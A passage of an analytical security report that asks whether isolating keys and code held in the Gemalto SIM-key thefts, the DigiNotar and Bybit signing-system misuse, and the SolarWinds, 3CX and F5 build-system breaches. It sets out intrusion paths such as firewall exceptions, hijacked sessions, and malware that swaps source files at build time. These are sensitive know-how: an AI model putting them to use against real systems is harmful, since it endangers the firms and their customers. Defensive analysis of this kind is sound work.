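The decryption key's isolation can be judged to have held only very tentatively, because that verdict rests on Curry's account, which conflicts with the June letter. If he is right, keeping the key apart from the file did more good than any defenses around the file. The failed attack in April is the clearest success for isolation in this case, but RSA achieved it by turning off the systems it needed to do business.

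### How a SIM card shares its key

A SIM card identifies a phone to a mobile network and contains a permanent secret key, the Ki. Manufacturers such as Gemalto burn a different Ki into each chip at a factory called a personalisation centre. The operator keeps a copy of the key alongside the subscriber's identity number, the IMSI, in a database called the Home Location Register.

When a phone connects, the network sends it a random number. The SIM combines this with its Ki and returns the result, and the network does the same calculation with its own copy of the Ki. If the results match, the network accepts the phone. The same inputs also produce a temporary key that encrypts the call. On second-generation (2G) networks, an eavesdropper who has the Ki and has recorded the random number and the encrypted call can work out the temporary key and decrypt the call, even if they obtained the Ki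 after making the recording.

Gemalto made about two billion SIM cards a year and supplied some 450 operators, according to The Intercept (2015), which first reported the breach. One shipment in 2011 carried 450,000 cards from its Mexican plant to Deutsche Telekom. An operator also needs a file of the keys for such a shipment before the cards will work. Manufacturers could send that file by courier, but email or File Transfer Protocol was more common.

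### Stealing keys on the way to the operator

The Intercept's story relied on documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA). Several came from GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart. *PCS Harvesting at Scale*, an internal GCHQ report dated 27 April 2010, describes how the agency collected SIM keys without going near the place where the manufacturer kept them.

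Operators and personalisation centres often emailed key files to each other or sent them by File Transfer Protocol. Some used simple encryption that GCHQ could break, and a few used none. GCHQ was already intercepting communications of people in the industry. Its analysts searched that collection for messages in which "IMSI" and "Ki" appeared close together, then reviewed the results by hand. A query might return several thousand messages, of which a few hundred were useful. The new report described tests of scripts that automated the searching and sorting.

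The Register (2015) counted more than 106,000 keys found in the trial, which ran over six two-week periods from the end of December 2009 to March 2010. Almost 85,000 of them belonged to one Somali operator. Somali networks were not on GCHQ's list of interest, so the agency passed that batch to the NSA. The Intercept wrote that the agencies had harvested millions of keys in these three months. In its own comparison, GCHQ attributes many of the larger batches to partners who supplied them on request, so the total does not measure what interception alone could achieve.

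The analyst wrote that even a few keys could often be used to generate much larger batches, but did not explain how. If so, some keys were not truly random, and a thief could calculate them without finding the file they were in.

The analyst also counted which organisations' email addresses appeared alongside the keys:

| Type of organisation | Times associated with key traffic |
| --- | --- |
| Makers of network hardware | 743 |
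| Network operators | 603 |
| General email providers | 298 |
| SIM suppliers | 38 |
| Other or unknown | 37 |

This surprised GCHQ, which had aimed most of its effort at SIM suppliers and operators. The analyst suggested that suppliers might be using stronger encryption, and noted that large ones already routinely used products such as PGP to exchange key data with operators.

A list of intercepts from one period in the spring of 2010 shows why other companies handled keys. It includes messages about new activations and replacement SIMs, and an 83-line message involving the Chinese hardware maker Huawei about an inconsistency in an operator's register. The keys in such messages had already reached the operator before someone sent them out again to deal with a routine fault, which isolating a SIM factory could not have prevented.

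### What GCHQ claimed to have inside Gemalto

GCHQ also broke into Gemalto itself. According to a slide from an internal GCHQ presentation, *CNE access to core mobile networks*, the agency had "successfully implanted several machines" at the company with malware and believed it had "their entire network". The slide adds that a team was working through the data.

The slide does not specify what counted as the entire network, and the Gemalto entry does not mention keys. In another entry, on the authentication servers of unnamed mobile operators, the agency said it could obtain several kinds of keys. An operator's register is another place outside the manufacturer's control where a Ki can be stolen.

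Other documents suggest that GCHQ had not reached the key store. According to The Intercept, the agency began an operation against Gemalto employees in France and Poland in 2011. One aim was to get into the French headquarters and from there into "core data repositories". In Poland, GCHQ hoped that employees' communications would lead it into one or more personalisation centres. It would not have needed either plan if it had already controlled the whole network.

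The order of events is uncertain, however. The Intercept described the GCHQ slide as part of a 2010 document, but an archive of Snowden's material dates the slide to 2011. If the slide came before the plans for France and Poland, its author was exaggerating or had only the office network in mind. If it came after them, those operations might have succeeded.

GCHQ selected its targets by reading their email. It noticed an employee in Thailand who sent PGP-encrypted files, and noted that he would be a good place to start if it wanted to expand the operation. It did not claim to have read the files. The encryption protected their contents, but the agency could tell from its use that he was handling something worth protecting.

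Neither agency would comment specifically on the thefts, according to *The Great SIM Heist* (Transcend Media Service, 2015).

### Gemalto's six-day inquiry

Gemalto learned about the operation from The Intercept's reporters. Its security team began investigating on the Wednesday before the story appeared and at first found no trace of a hack. Gemalto (2015) published its findings on 25 February 2015, six days after the story and about four years after the latest events it described.

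Gemalto thought an operation by the NSA and GCHQ had "probably happened". It tentatively linked the operation to two sophisticated attacks it had noticed at the time. In June 2010, someone tried to spy on the office network of a French site. In July, someone sent a mobile operator fake emails from Gemalto addresses, with an attachment that could download malware. Attackers also tried several times to get into the computers of employees who regularly dealt with customers.

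According to Gemalto, the intruders reached only its office networks, which did not hold SIM keys. It found no breach in the systems that ran its SIM business. Those systems were on a separate network, isolated from the company's other secure networks and not connected to external ones. Gemalto argued that this design explained why the agencies had tried to intercept keys in transit. It had introduced a secure transfer system for key files well before 2010, and thought that keys could have been stolen only in the rare cases when that system was not used.

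Outside experts did not believe that the company could know this so soon. Ronald Prins, a co-founder of the Dutch security firm Fox-IT, said in The Intercept's *Gemalto Doesn’t Know What It Doesn’t Know* (2015) that a true forensic investigation of such a complex environment was not possible in the time, and that the company's inquiry looked more like a damage assessment. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, said it was "not an investigation at all". Christopher Soghoian of the American Civil Liberties Union suspected that Gemalto had simply asked its security team which attacks it had detected over the years, which would not reveal the ones it had missed.

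Gemalto's description of its method supports Soghoian. The company relied in particular on the leaked documents and its monitoring tools' records of past attempts. The two main incidents it described date from the summer of 2010, and one was an attack on a customer. Yet GCHQ was still targeting more than a dozen Gemalto sites in May 2011. Either those later attempts failed early or Gemalto never detected them.

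Gemalto also had a strong motive to reassure people. Its market value had at one point fallen by half a billion dollars after the story, and Deutsche Telekom was changing the encryption algorithms on the SIM cards it bought from Gemalto. Gemalto did not answer the doubts with more evidence, and had said when it released its findings that it would not comment again unless something significant happened. Its chief executive, Olivier Piou, ruled out legal action because the conclusions would be difficult to prove in court.

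### Comparing the two accounts

| Subject | The agencies' documents | Gemalto's findings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Office computers | Malware on several machines | Attacks reached the office networks |
| Key store and factories | A belief that GCHQ had the "entire network", but plans in 2011 to reach core data and personalisation centres | No breach found; isolated networks |
| Keys in transit | Many keys intercepted, with few traces of SIM suppliers | Theft possible only in rare cases |
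| Gemalto's factories | A list that includes centres in Japan, Colombia and Italy | No centres in those countries at the time |

The two accounts agree more than the public argument in 2015 suggested. Both place the intruders on office machines and describe the theft of keys in transit. They conflict directly only over the phrase "entire network". The agency was wrong about where Gemalto had factories, so it probably did not have a complete view of the company's systems.

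Gemalto read the documents in its own favour when it said that GCHQ's technique had failed against Pakistani operators because they used secure transfers. The analyst had offered this only as a possibility, and had also suggested that GCHQ might have been targeting those networks badly. Gemalto had a stronger case about Somalia. It had never sold SIM cards to the Somali operator, so the largest batch in the trial cannot have been stolen from Gemalto. It also had no dealings with three of the other eleven operators in the documents.

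Gemalto's description of its isolation is also incomplete, because it does not explain how key files got from the isolated systems to the secure transfer system. A network with no external connection cannot send a file to an operator, so someone or something must have carried the files between the two. The employees who dealt with customers were probably close to that route, and someone had tried to get into their computers.

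Moderate evidence suggests that Gemalto's key store held, at least until May 2011. Gemalto's own assurance adds little, because its inquiry was unlikely to find a well-hidden intruder. The agencies' documents are better evidence, because in 2011 they still described the factories as places the agencies hoped to reach. However, only some of these documents are public, and those record no failed attempt to break into the isolated networks. GCHQ may have focused mainly on intercepting email because that was easier, whether or not it could have broken into the factories.

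The keys that GCHQ intercepted were outside the isolated production environments. The evidence for this is strong for the industry as a whole, because the agency counted the keys in an internal report. It is weaker for Gemalto's keys. The company conceded that exceptions to its secure transfers could have led to theft, but nobody has publicly traced a stolen batch to one of its factories.

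## DigiNotar and Safe{Wallet}: signing systems misused without theft of the keys

Gemalto had to send its customers copies of the keys it made, but a firm that only signs things can keep its key in a hardware security module (HSM) and send out only signatures. DigiNotar, a Dutch company that certified the identity of websites, worked this way in 2011. Staff at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit did something similar in 2025 with small hardware devices and a service called Safe{Wallet}. Intruders got the signatures they wanted from both, apparently without holding the keys.

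### What a certificate authority does

A browser connecting to google.com verifies that the server belongs to Google by checking its certificate, a small file, signed by a certificate authority, that ties the website's name to a cryptographic key. Browsers and operating systems come with a list of trusted authorities and normally accept a signature from any of them. DigiNotar was on those lists, so anyone who could make it sign certificates could impersonate almost any website.

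A certificate authority has to check who is asking before it signs. *Black Tulip* (2012), the final report by Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated the breach, describes DigiNotar's normal procedure. A customer applied on a public website, and a service in the most protected part of the network collected the application from an intermediate server. Staff vetted the applicant, and a second person had to agree. An employee in a separate room then sent the request to an authority server, where software signed it automatically with a key in the HSM. The key worked only after an authorised employee had activated it with a smartcard and a PIN.

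The authority servers and the HSM were in a room behind a pair of interlocking doors, and staff needed a hand scan and another PIN to enter. The machines were on a network segment called Secure-net, which nobody could reach directly from the internet.

Fox-IT is an unusually good source. DigiNotar hired the firm at first, but within days the Dutch government took control of DigiNotar and commissioned the rest of the work. DigiNotar was bankrupt by 20 September 2011, so there was no business left to protect when Fox-IT wrote the final report. The investigators copied the disks of 265 systems and had two months of firewall logs.

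### From the web servers to the secure segment

DigiNotar had divided its network into 24 internal segments with a firewall between them. The general layout followed good practice, but many of the firewall's 156 rules were exceptions that let particular kinds of traffic pass between segments.

The intruder broke into two public web servers on 17 June 2011 through known flaws in outdated software. They installed scripts to move files in and out, and for the next month used the servers as a relay between the internet and the rest of the network.

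One of the exceptions allowed a web server to query a database server in the office network. A configuration file on the web server contained a username and password for that database. By the end of the same day, the intruder was running programs on the database server, probably after logging in with that password.

The intruder took another two weeks to get into Secure-net. On 29 June the intruder was scanning it from the web servers and the office network, and the firewall blocked many of the attempts. Early the next morning, however, the office database server opened web connections to an application server inside Secure-net. The first clearly suspicious traffic from within the segment came from a production workstation in the early hours of 1 July. Fox-IT never examined that workstation and could not determine how the intruder had got in. Possible routes included the production workstations,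 which needed both customer records from the office network and access to the authority servers, and the remote sessions that administrators could open on any system from their own desks.

The intruder still had to operate these machines from abroad. The firewall stopped direct attempts. On the night of 4 July it blocked 54 connections from one authority server, some of them addressed to a machine that the intruder used on the internet. But it allowed connections from Secure-net to the public web servers, including on the port normally used for encrypted web traffic. The intruder used custom programs to run remote desktop sessions over such connections, through the hacked web servers, and could then see an authority server's screen and use its mouse and keyboard.

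Separate accounts might still have contained the damage. But in *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach*, an interim report for Fox-IT a week after the breach became public, Prins (2011) wrote that all the authority servers belonged to one Windows domain, a group of machines that share a set of accounts. A single administrator's username and password therefore gave access to every server, and the password was weak enough to find by trying possibilities.

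There is strong evidence that the intruder crossed into DigiNotar's Secure-net. Unlike Yahoo, as far as the evidence shows, DigiNotar had a real boundary. It included locked doors and a firewall that repeatedly blocked the intruder, and it held for two weeks.

### How the HSM came to sign false certificates

To forge a certificate, an intruder needed control of an authority server, and the matching key had to be active in the HSM. The keys for most of DigiNotar's authorities were probably active. An authority regularly publishes a signed list of the certificates it has withdrawn, and Fox-IT found automatically signed lists on six of the eight authority servers. Automatic signing is possible only if the key is active when the list is due.

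The HSM could not distinguish legitimate requests from fraudulent ones because both came from the same server through the same software. DigiNotar did all its vetting before requests reached that server, so an intruder already on the server bypassed the vetting.

The intruder began experimenting with DigiNotar's signing software on 2 July, crashed part of it, and then wrote scripts in the software's own specialised language. The first false certificate appeared on 10 July, and by midnight there were 283. Another 124 followed on 18 July and 124 more on 20 July. DigiNotar said the last batch duplicated the one before and that it had already taken steps to stop those certificates getting out.

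That makes 531 known false certificates, for names that included Google, Skype, Facebook and the CIA. The true number may be higher, because the servers kept their logs on their own disks, where the intruder could alter them, and someone had deleted records from the databases.

DigiNotar discovered the certificates on 19 July, when staff repaired a routine test that compared issued certificates with the office records. They revoked the ones they found and believed by the end of the month that they had contained the breach. They had missed a certificate covering all of Google's sites, because its serial number survived only in a deleted file.

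### Whether any key left the HSM

There is no evidence that the intruder extracted a key from the HSM, but investigators could not use the device's logs to rule this out. The HSM erased its logs whenever it was turned off, and someone had turned it off before the investigators arrived.

The intruder's behaviour is more informative. They were still producing certificates on DigiNotar's servers on 18 July, and had set up an automatic process to send files from one of the servers to their relay. Someone with a copy of the signing key could have made certificates on their own computer without risking discovery. The right verdict for the keys that signed the false certificates is therefore "used in place", with strong evidence that the intruder used them and moderate evidence that the keys never left DigiNotar.

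It is unclear whether the intruders obtained keys stored outside the HSM. Fox-IT listed 125 names of files that had passed through the relay, including "tijdstempel.pfx". "Tijdstempel" is Dutch for "time stamp", and .pfx files usually contain a certificate and its private key. Fox-IT did not discuss the file's contents in its report. The investigators also left open whether a customer database in Secure-net had contained private keys or passwords.

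One key, belonging to an authority that issued certificates for card payments in shops, appears to have escaped misuse. The intruder had taken over the authority's server and installed a password-cracking tool there, but the smartcard needed to activate the key had reportedly been in a vault the whole time. The server's signing log showed no activity during the intrusion, and this was the only authority that Fox-IT cleared. The key's isolation seems to have held, although the detail about the vault comes from DigiNotar itself. The key was protected because someone had to fetch the card to activate it, which also meant that the authority could not sign anything automatically while the card was in the vault.

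### The interception in Iran

An attacker with a false Google certificate can secretly read the traffic between a user and Google, but must first divert it. Someone diverted such traffic on a large scale in Iran in August 2011.

Many browsers check with the issuing authority whether a certificate is still valid. According to DigiNotar's records, its server returned "good" for the false Google certificate to 298,140 different internet addresses, about 95% of them in Iran. (Prins's interim figure had been over 99%.) Roughly 300,000 people were therefore affected, but this is a loose estimate, since several people can share an address and some older browsers never check. The attackers could have taken passwords, login cookies and the contents of emails.

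The server answered "good" because the technical standard required that reply even for serial numbers the server had never seen. On 1 September DigiNotar reversed the rule and treated every certificate missing from its records as revoked. Google's database of issued login tokens relies on the same idea. At DigiNotar, the change could not restore trust because the intruder might have been able to make false certificates with the same serial numbers as genuine ones. Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists.

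The interception came to light on 28 August, when an Iranian user of Google's Chrome browser posted a warning message on a support forum. Chrome made an extra check on certificates for Google's own sites instead of relying on DigiNotar's signature alone.

Several traces place the intruder in Iran. The intruder usually connected through machines in other countries, but once connected directly by mistake and corrected this five seconds later, exposing the address of an Iranian broadband subscriber. The same address had been used to test a false certificate for Yahoo. One script contained a Persian slogan that had also appeared after a March 2011 attack on Comodo, another certificate authority.

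Nobody has publicly proved that a government was involved. Mass interception of citizens' email is something a state would want, and the false certificates were of little obvious use to a thief. But Fox-IT thought the attackers had most likely diverted traffic by feeding false website addresses to DNS servers, which does not require control of a country's network. The person who broke into DigiNotar may also have passed the certificate to someone else, although the first three validity checks on it came from an IP address linked to the break-in.

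### A wallet that needs several approvals

Bybit kept much of its customers' ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, in a cold wallet. *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, in Communications of the ACM, defines this as a wallet that stores cryptocurrency offline. The funds are entries in Ethereum's public ledger, and the keys that can move them are kept offline.

Bybit's wallet was a program on that ledger, and it carried out any instruction that enough of its listed approvers had signed. Bybit required three signatures, according to *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025), a study by the security firm NCC Group. A thief who stole only one or two approvers' keys could not move any funds. The approvers kept their keys in hardware wallets, pocket devices that sign on request much as an HSM does.

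The approvers created their instructions on a website run by Safe{Wallet}. One of them would propose a transfer and sign it, and the service then passed the proposal to the others. Once the proposal had three signatures, anyone could submit the transaction to Ethereum. The website never held a key, but it prepared the data sent to each device for signing.

### One developer's laptop

A developer at Safe{Wallet}, one of very few staff with elevated access, downloaded a malicious project on 4 February 2025, probably after being tricked into it. The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025) quotes the company's findings from an investigation with Google's Mandiant. The hackers took over the developer's active sessions with Amazon's cloud service, where Safe{Wallet} kept its website. The developer had already passed the second login check, so the hackers did not have to.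 They timed their activity to fit the developer's working hours.

On 19 February the hackers altered one of the website's program files. Sygnia, which investigated the theft, confirmed the change from copies in Chrome's browser cache (Sikder, 2025, *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds*). They put clean files back two minutes after the theft, according to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine*.

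The storage behind the website was part of Safe{Wallet}'s production environment because it delivered the live page to users, so the verdict is "crossed". The hackers came in through the developer's session, which was a permitted connection. The evidence is strong because the investigators on both sides agree and Safe{Wallet} had a commercial reason to dispute the finding. Safe{Wallet}'s own investigation has gaps because the hackers had removed their malware and cleared the laptop's command history.

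The Safe Ecosystem Foundation, which promotes the technology, stressed that outside researchers had found no vulnerability in the source code or in the wallet program. The claim is credible, but Bybit was still not protected, because its approvers received an altered copy of the page from the cloud.

### What the approvers signed

For most visitors, the altered page behaved normally. Rivas and colleagues reconstructed what it did on 21 February, when Bybit's staff set out to make a routine transfer from the cold wallet:

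1. The code recognised Bybit's wallet and saved a copy of the real transaction.
2. It substituted a different transaction and sent that to the approver's device for signing.
3. After the approver had confirmed, it put the details of the real transaction back on the page and kept the signature for the false one.

The wallet's three-signature rule worked as designed, but the false transaction that the approvers signed removed it. The transaction made the wallet run the hackers' code as though it were the wallet's own. That code had a function named "transfer", which looked harmless. It moved no money, but it overwrote the entry that specified which program the wallet ran. From then on the wallet ran the hackers' program, and they could empty it without any further approval.

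Bybit lost about $1.5 billion in tokens this way, including about 400,000 ether. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributed the theft to North Korea within a week. The notice lists addresses that held the stolen funds but does not explain how the bureau identified the thieves. Rivas and colleagues credit an independent investigator known as ZachXBT with linking the movement of the money to the North Korean group Lazarus. The attribution is much firmer than the one for DigiNotar.

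The approvers might have noticed the substitution on their devices. Some hardware wallets display the fields of a transaction, which would have shown the changed recipient and type of operation. Others show only a code that no person can interpret, so users have to sign blind. According to Communications of the ACM, Bybit's approvers confirmed the transaction without verifying its full details on the device. Those details were hard to read even on a good screen, and Bybit had approved a legitimate transaction of the same unusual type five weeks earlier.

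Sygnia's investigation "did not find any compromise of Bybit's infrastructure", as quoted in DL News' *Hack of wallet provider is behind $1.4bn Bybit theft, investigation finds*. The finding was provisional, but the hackers did not need to enter Bybit's network. They misused the approvers' keys without taking them. The evidence for this is very strong, because the ledger shows valid signatures on the false transaction and investigators recovered the code that had obtained them.

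### Isolation against copying and against misuse

On the available evidence, the signing devices at DigiNotar and Bybit protected their keys from theft, but each company's security also depended on the system that prepared the signing requests. The intruder controlled the server that did this at DigiNotar. Bybit relied on another company's web page, so isolating its own network more strictly would not have changed what the page sent.

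Human approval helps only if the approvers have their own source of information. Bybit had three approvers, but all relied on the same website, so one altered file could deceive them all. Rivas and colleagues suggested a simpler wallet program that could make only ordinary transfers, which would have left no way to replace the wallet's rules. They also thought a separate service inside Bybit that checked each transaction against a fixed policy might have prevented the theft. That service would also have to be out of the intruder's reach and act before the third signature, because the hackers could then submit the transaction themselves.

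An intruder who never had a copy of the key can no longer use it once the firm removes them. How much this helps depends on how much harm one signature can do. DigiNotar's last known false certificate dates from 20 July, but the Google certificate issued ten days earlier would have stayed valid until July 2013 if nobody had revoked it. Bybit lost everything in the wallet through signatures on a single transaction.

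Stealing a file differs from stealing a signature because the thief needs a copy of the file, and making a system use it once does not provide one. An intruder who tricks a mail server into displaying a message does not get the server's source code, just as one who gets an answer from an AI model does not get the model's weights. A barrier that reliably prevents copying deals with the main danger to such files, even if an intruder can still misuse the system behind it. The two thefts of signatures are therefore weaker evidence against isolating files than they first appear.

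The intruder's crossing into Secure-net is a more serious warning. The keys stayed in the HSM because it had no function for exporting them, but the ordinary files on the servers around it had no such protection. Fox-IT recovered file names from the relay, including "lastdb.zip" and "qualifieddata.zip", the second apparently named after the server that issued legally binding signatures. Investigators could not establish what most of these archives contained, but the intruder had a working route for copying files out of DigiNotar's most protected segment.

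## SolarWinds, 3CX and F5: development and build systems

DigiNotar's most protected servers mainly signed certificates. Systems for developing and building software take in code from many developers and produce software for every customer, so a firm can't close them off in either direction. In 2020, Russian intelligence used the build system of SolarWinds, an American software company, to reach the company's customers. North Korean hackers did the same in 2023 with 3CX, which makes business phone software. At F5, intruders copied source code from a development environment, but the company found no sign that they had changed a product.

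### Why build systems are hard to isolate

A change to a program starts on a developer's computer. The developer uploads it to the source repository, where a colleague may review it. A build server then fetches the code, along with libraries that outsiders wrote, and compiles everything into a runnable program. The firm signs the program and puts it on a download server, and many customers' machines install it automatically.

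Each step needs a permitted connection. A firewall can limit which machines connect, but it has to let code through, and code is what an intruder wants to insert or steal.

Readers of Schneier's (2025) blog post *Serious F5 Breach* argued over whether firms could physically separate development from the internet. One thought that a firm that moved its code around on DVDs would soon lose its programmers. Another replied that air-gapped development exists and that a local company works this way. This reader said that each developer gets at least two workstations, that the firm sets fixed procedures for moving files between them, and that DVDs are practical for anyone who releases software a few times a month. These are only anecdotes, and a disc can still carry a malicious library. But an intruder would find it much harder to direct malware on a machine with no outside connection.

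Changing a product is harder than copying its source code. To copy the code, an intruder only needs to get one copy out. To change the product, the intruder has to write to the repository or the build server, avoid breaking the program, and keep the change in place until the firm ships it. Changing the product is also riskier, because every customer then receives a copy of the evidence. The intruders who took source code from Microsoft and Cloudflare are not known to have altered either firm's products.

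The signing system signs whatever reaches it, as DigiNotar's HSM did, so the firm's signature does not protect customers from a change that an intruder makes to the software before it is signed.

### SolarWinds: a clean repository and an altered product

SolarWinds makes Orion, which large organisations use to monitor their networks. Orion needs wide access to those networks, which made it an attractive way in for intruders. In April 2021 the US government attributed the SolarWinds attack to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service.

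SolarWinds first dated the intrusion to September 2019, but later found signs of it from January of that year. The October 2019 version of Orion contained harmless changes, and SolarWinds concluded that the intruders had been testing whether they could get code into a build. They learned that an altered file would pass through compiling, signing and distribution undetected, and they added the back door in February 2020.

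CrowdStrike, a security firm that SolarWinds hired, recovered the program that inserted the back door and named it Sunspot. Sunspot ran on the build server and checked every second whether the compiler was running. When the compiler started on Orion, Sunspot replaced one source file with a version that contained the back door, then restored the original after the build. Before replacing the file, it checked that the original matched the version the intruders expected, because a mismatch might have made the build fail and led a developer to investigate. It also suppressed warnings that the extra code could have caused.

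The back door was never in Orion's source repository, as SolarWinds told US regulators in December 2020, so reviewing the code there would not have revealed it. SolarWinds signed the altered program as it signed every release, so the intruders did not need the signing key.

Customers downloaded the affected versions, which came from one build server, between March and June 2020. SolarWinds estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed one. The back door stayed idle for up to two weeks before contacting the intruders. They followed up on only a small fraction of these customers. SolarWinds later estimated that fewer than 100 had been hacked through the back door, while the White House counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies.

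The intruders removed Sunspot in June, but nobody noticed the back door until December, when the security company FireEye traced a theft of its own tools to Orion. The intruders may also have read a lot of source code. SolarWinds said in May 2021 that they had created and moved files that it believed contained code for Orion and other products, though it could not determine what was in the files.

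### What separated the build server, and the securities case

SolarWinds and CrowdStrike described the malware on the build server in detail, but said much less about what separated that server from the corporate network. The most specific claims about this come from an October 2023 lawsuit in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accused SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, of misleading investors about the company's security.

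According to the SEC, the intruders logged in through SolarWinds' remote-access virtual private network (VPN), using stolen credentials and a device the company did not manage. An engineer had warned in 2018 that the VPN allowed such devices and that someone could exploit this without being noticed until too late. The SEC also alleged that too many employees had administrator rights. If this is accurate, much of the separation depended on passwords.

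No court decided whether it was. In July 2024 a federal judge dismissed most of the case. He ruled that the law on internal accounting controls does not cover cybersecurity, and he rejected the claims about how SolarWinds disclosed the attack. He let the SEC pursue its claim that a security statement on the company's website misrepresented its access controls and passwords. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a violation, so the ruling was not a finding against SolarWinds. The SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025, before any trial, on terms that prevent it from suing again over the same claims.

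The engineer's warning is still useful evidence because the SEC quoted it from the company's internal documents, but it concerns the way into the corporate network. The case left open how the intruders got from there to the build server and whether anything slowed them down.

After the breach, SolarWinds began building its software several times in parallel, in separate environments with different credentials, and comparing the results. An intruder using a program like Sunspot would have to infect every environment or leave a visible difference between the builds. The comparison would not catch a malicious change in the repository, because every build would contain it.

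### 3CX: two build environments, one stolen login

In March 2023, security firms noticed that 3CX's desktop app was behaving like malware. 3CX said it had more than 600,000 corporate customers at the time. Google's Mandiant investigated for the company and attributed the attack to a group with links to North Korea.

The hackers got into 3CX through X_TRADER, a program for financial traders that a 3CX employee had installed on a personal computer in 2022. Its maker, Trading Technologies, had retired the program in 2020 but still offered it for download, and hackers had hidden a back door in the installer, which carried the company's valid signature. Mandiant concluded that the hackers stole the employee's 3CX login from that computer. Their first known connection to the 3CX network came two days later, through the VPN. Mandiant said it had never seen one attack through a software product lead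 to another.

From there the hackers collected more credentials, used a publicly available tool to relay connections between machines, and got into 3CX's Windows and macOS build environments. In the Windows environment, Mandiant found a launcher called Taxhaul and a downloader called Coldcat, which ran with full system privileges. Taxhaul started whenever a Windows service loaded it in place of a genuine file. The hackers had encrypted its contents so that only the infected machine could decrypt them, which makes a copy harder to analyse elsewhere. On the macOS build server, Mandiant found a different back door, Poolrat, which the hackers had set to start automatically in the background.

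3CX had two build environments because Windows and macOS programs need different tools, and it did not use one to check the other. The case is still a warning that parallel builds help only if an intruder who takes over one environment can't use the same access to take over another.

It is less clear where the harmful code was inserted at 3CX than at SolarWinds. 3CX's security chief first said the problem seemed to be in a bundled library, which the company had compiled into the app from its repository. The library's maintainers replied that they distribute only source code and that nobody had tampered with it. The hackers may have altered a file in 3CX's repository, on its build servers or both.

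Customers received the altered app with 3CX's signature, and the macOS version had also passed Apple's automated check for malware. The security firm Kaspersky found another back door on fewer than ten customers' machines and reported that the hackers were particularly interested in cryptocurrency companies. As at SolarWinds, the hackers sent altered software to a very large number of customers in order to target a few.

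3CX admitted shipping the altered apps, and researchers examined copies, so the alteration is not in doubt. The published accounts describe no barrier between the VPN and the build servers, so the verdict of "crossed" is better evidence of the hackers' access than of the strength of any boundary.

### What the intruders took from F5

F5 sells BIG-IP, a family of hardware and software that organisations put in front of their applications to distribute traffic and keep attackers out. According to F5's *Form 8-K* (2025), a report to US regulators, the company learned on 9 August 2025 that a state-backed intruder had "long-term, persistent access" to its systems. The Department of Justice allowed F5 to delay announcing the breach until 15 October.

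The intruders had entered the development environment for BIG-IP and a platform that engineers used to share knowledge. They copied part of the BIG-IP source code and information about flaws that F5 was still fixing.

A Bloomberg report carried by Insurance Journal (2025), citing unnamed people briefed by F5, dated the break-in to late 2023. These people said the intruders exploited BIG-IP software that F5 had left vulnerable and exposed to the internet, against its own guidelines for customers. The intruders then moved to the company's virtual machines and did almost nothing for more than a year.

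Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Hackers Blamed for Severe Breach at US Cyber Firm F5 (2)* (2025) attributed the attack to Chinese state hackers, again citing unnamed people. A Chinese official called the claim groundless. The intruders reportedly used Brickstorm, the malware used in the espionage campaign that Yoder and colleagues tracked. That supports the attribution, but The Hacker News got no comment from Google's analysts about the case.

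Intruders who read a product's source code can use it to attack customers without changing the product. NCSC's *Confirmed compromise of F5 network* warned that the intruders could study the code for logical flaws and write programs to exploit them. Michael Sikorski of the security company Palo Alto Networks told The Hacker News that this generally takes time, but that the intruders had also stolen F5's notes on flaws with no public fix, which gave them a head start. F5 disclosed 45 flaws that quarter, up from six the quarter before. The US government gave its civilian agencies a week to install F5's updates.

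F5 found no evidence that anyone had accessed its customer-relations, financial or support systems, or iHealth, its diagnostic service. But some files from the engineers' platform described how particular customers had set up their F5 products. *Lessons we are learning from our security incident* (2025), by F5's security chief, Christopher Burger, described these files as mainly internal notes about dealings with customers that staff could use to troubleshoot and fix bugs. Like Yahoo's backup and the SIM keys in operators' emails, they were working copies that staff kept outside the main systems.

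### What the outside reviewers checked

F5 said it had no evidence of changes to its source code or its build and release pipelines, the automated steps that turn code into a product and deliver it. It said two security firms, NCC Group and IOActive, had validated this assessment.

NCC Group assigned 76 consultants to the source code, and they spent 551 person-days on it, or about a week each. They reviewed critical components of BIG-IP and the parts of the build pipeline that F5 had designated as critical, so F5 chose what they saw. According to CyberScoop's *F5 discloses breach tied to nation-state threat actor*, both firms attested that they had found no critical flaws in the code and no evidence of exploited defects in the development environment. NCC Group also reported no malicious code or back doors "thus far". Help Net Security's *F5 data breach* (2025) noted that both firms were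 still reviewing the remaining code and pipeline components when F5 announced the result.

Reading source code would not have exposed Sunspot, because SolarWinds' repository was clean. The pipeline review matters more because it might find a program that swaps files during a build, but the SolarWinds intruders removed Sunspot six months before anyone looked for it. A stronger test is to rebuild old releases from their source and compare them with what customers received. F5's statements do not mention such a test.

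These reviews also could not show that nobody had entered the build system. An intruder can log in to a build server, look around and copy files without changing any code. Only logs would record such a visit, and F5 told customers that its findings rested on "available logs". It has not published how far back they go. Insurance Journal's source said that intruders go quiet to outlast the logs of firms that keep them for about a year. If F5 kept its logs that long, investigators in August 2025 had none from at least the first seven months of the intrusion, when the intruders were probably establishing themselves.

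F5's claim that nobody altered the product is stronger than any claim that nobody got in, because a change to a shipped product survives in thousands of copies outside the company, where neither F5 nor the intruders can delete it.

### Whether the intruders controlled the update system

A press report that Schneier quoted at length went much further than F5's filing. According to the report, F5 said hackers "took control of the network segment" it uses to create and distribute BIG-IP updates. The report also discussed the dangers of "control of the build system".

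F5 did not say this in its filing or its statement to customers. It acknowledged long-term access to the "product development environment", a vague term that the reporter may have taken to include the machines that build and distribute updates. That reading is possible, but access to an environment does not mean control of everything in it.

F5's wording, however, leaves open the possibility that the intruders accessed the BIG-IP build and release pipelines without modifying them. For NGINX, a widely used web server that it also develops, the company said it had no evidence that the intruders "accessed or modified" the source code or the development environment. It used the same two verbs for its cloud services. For the BIG-IP pipelines, it said only that it had no evidence of "modification". Companies draft such filings carefully, and F5 may have omitted access because it knew of some or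 could not rule it out.

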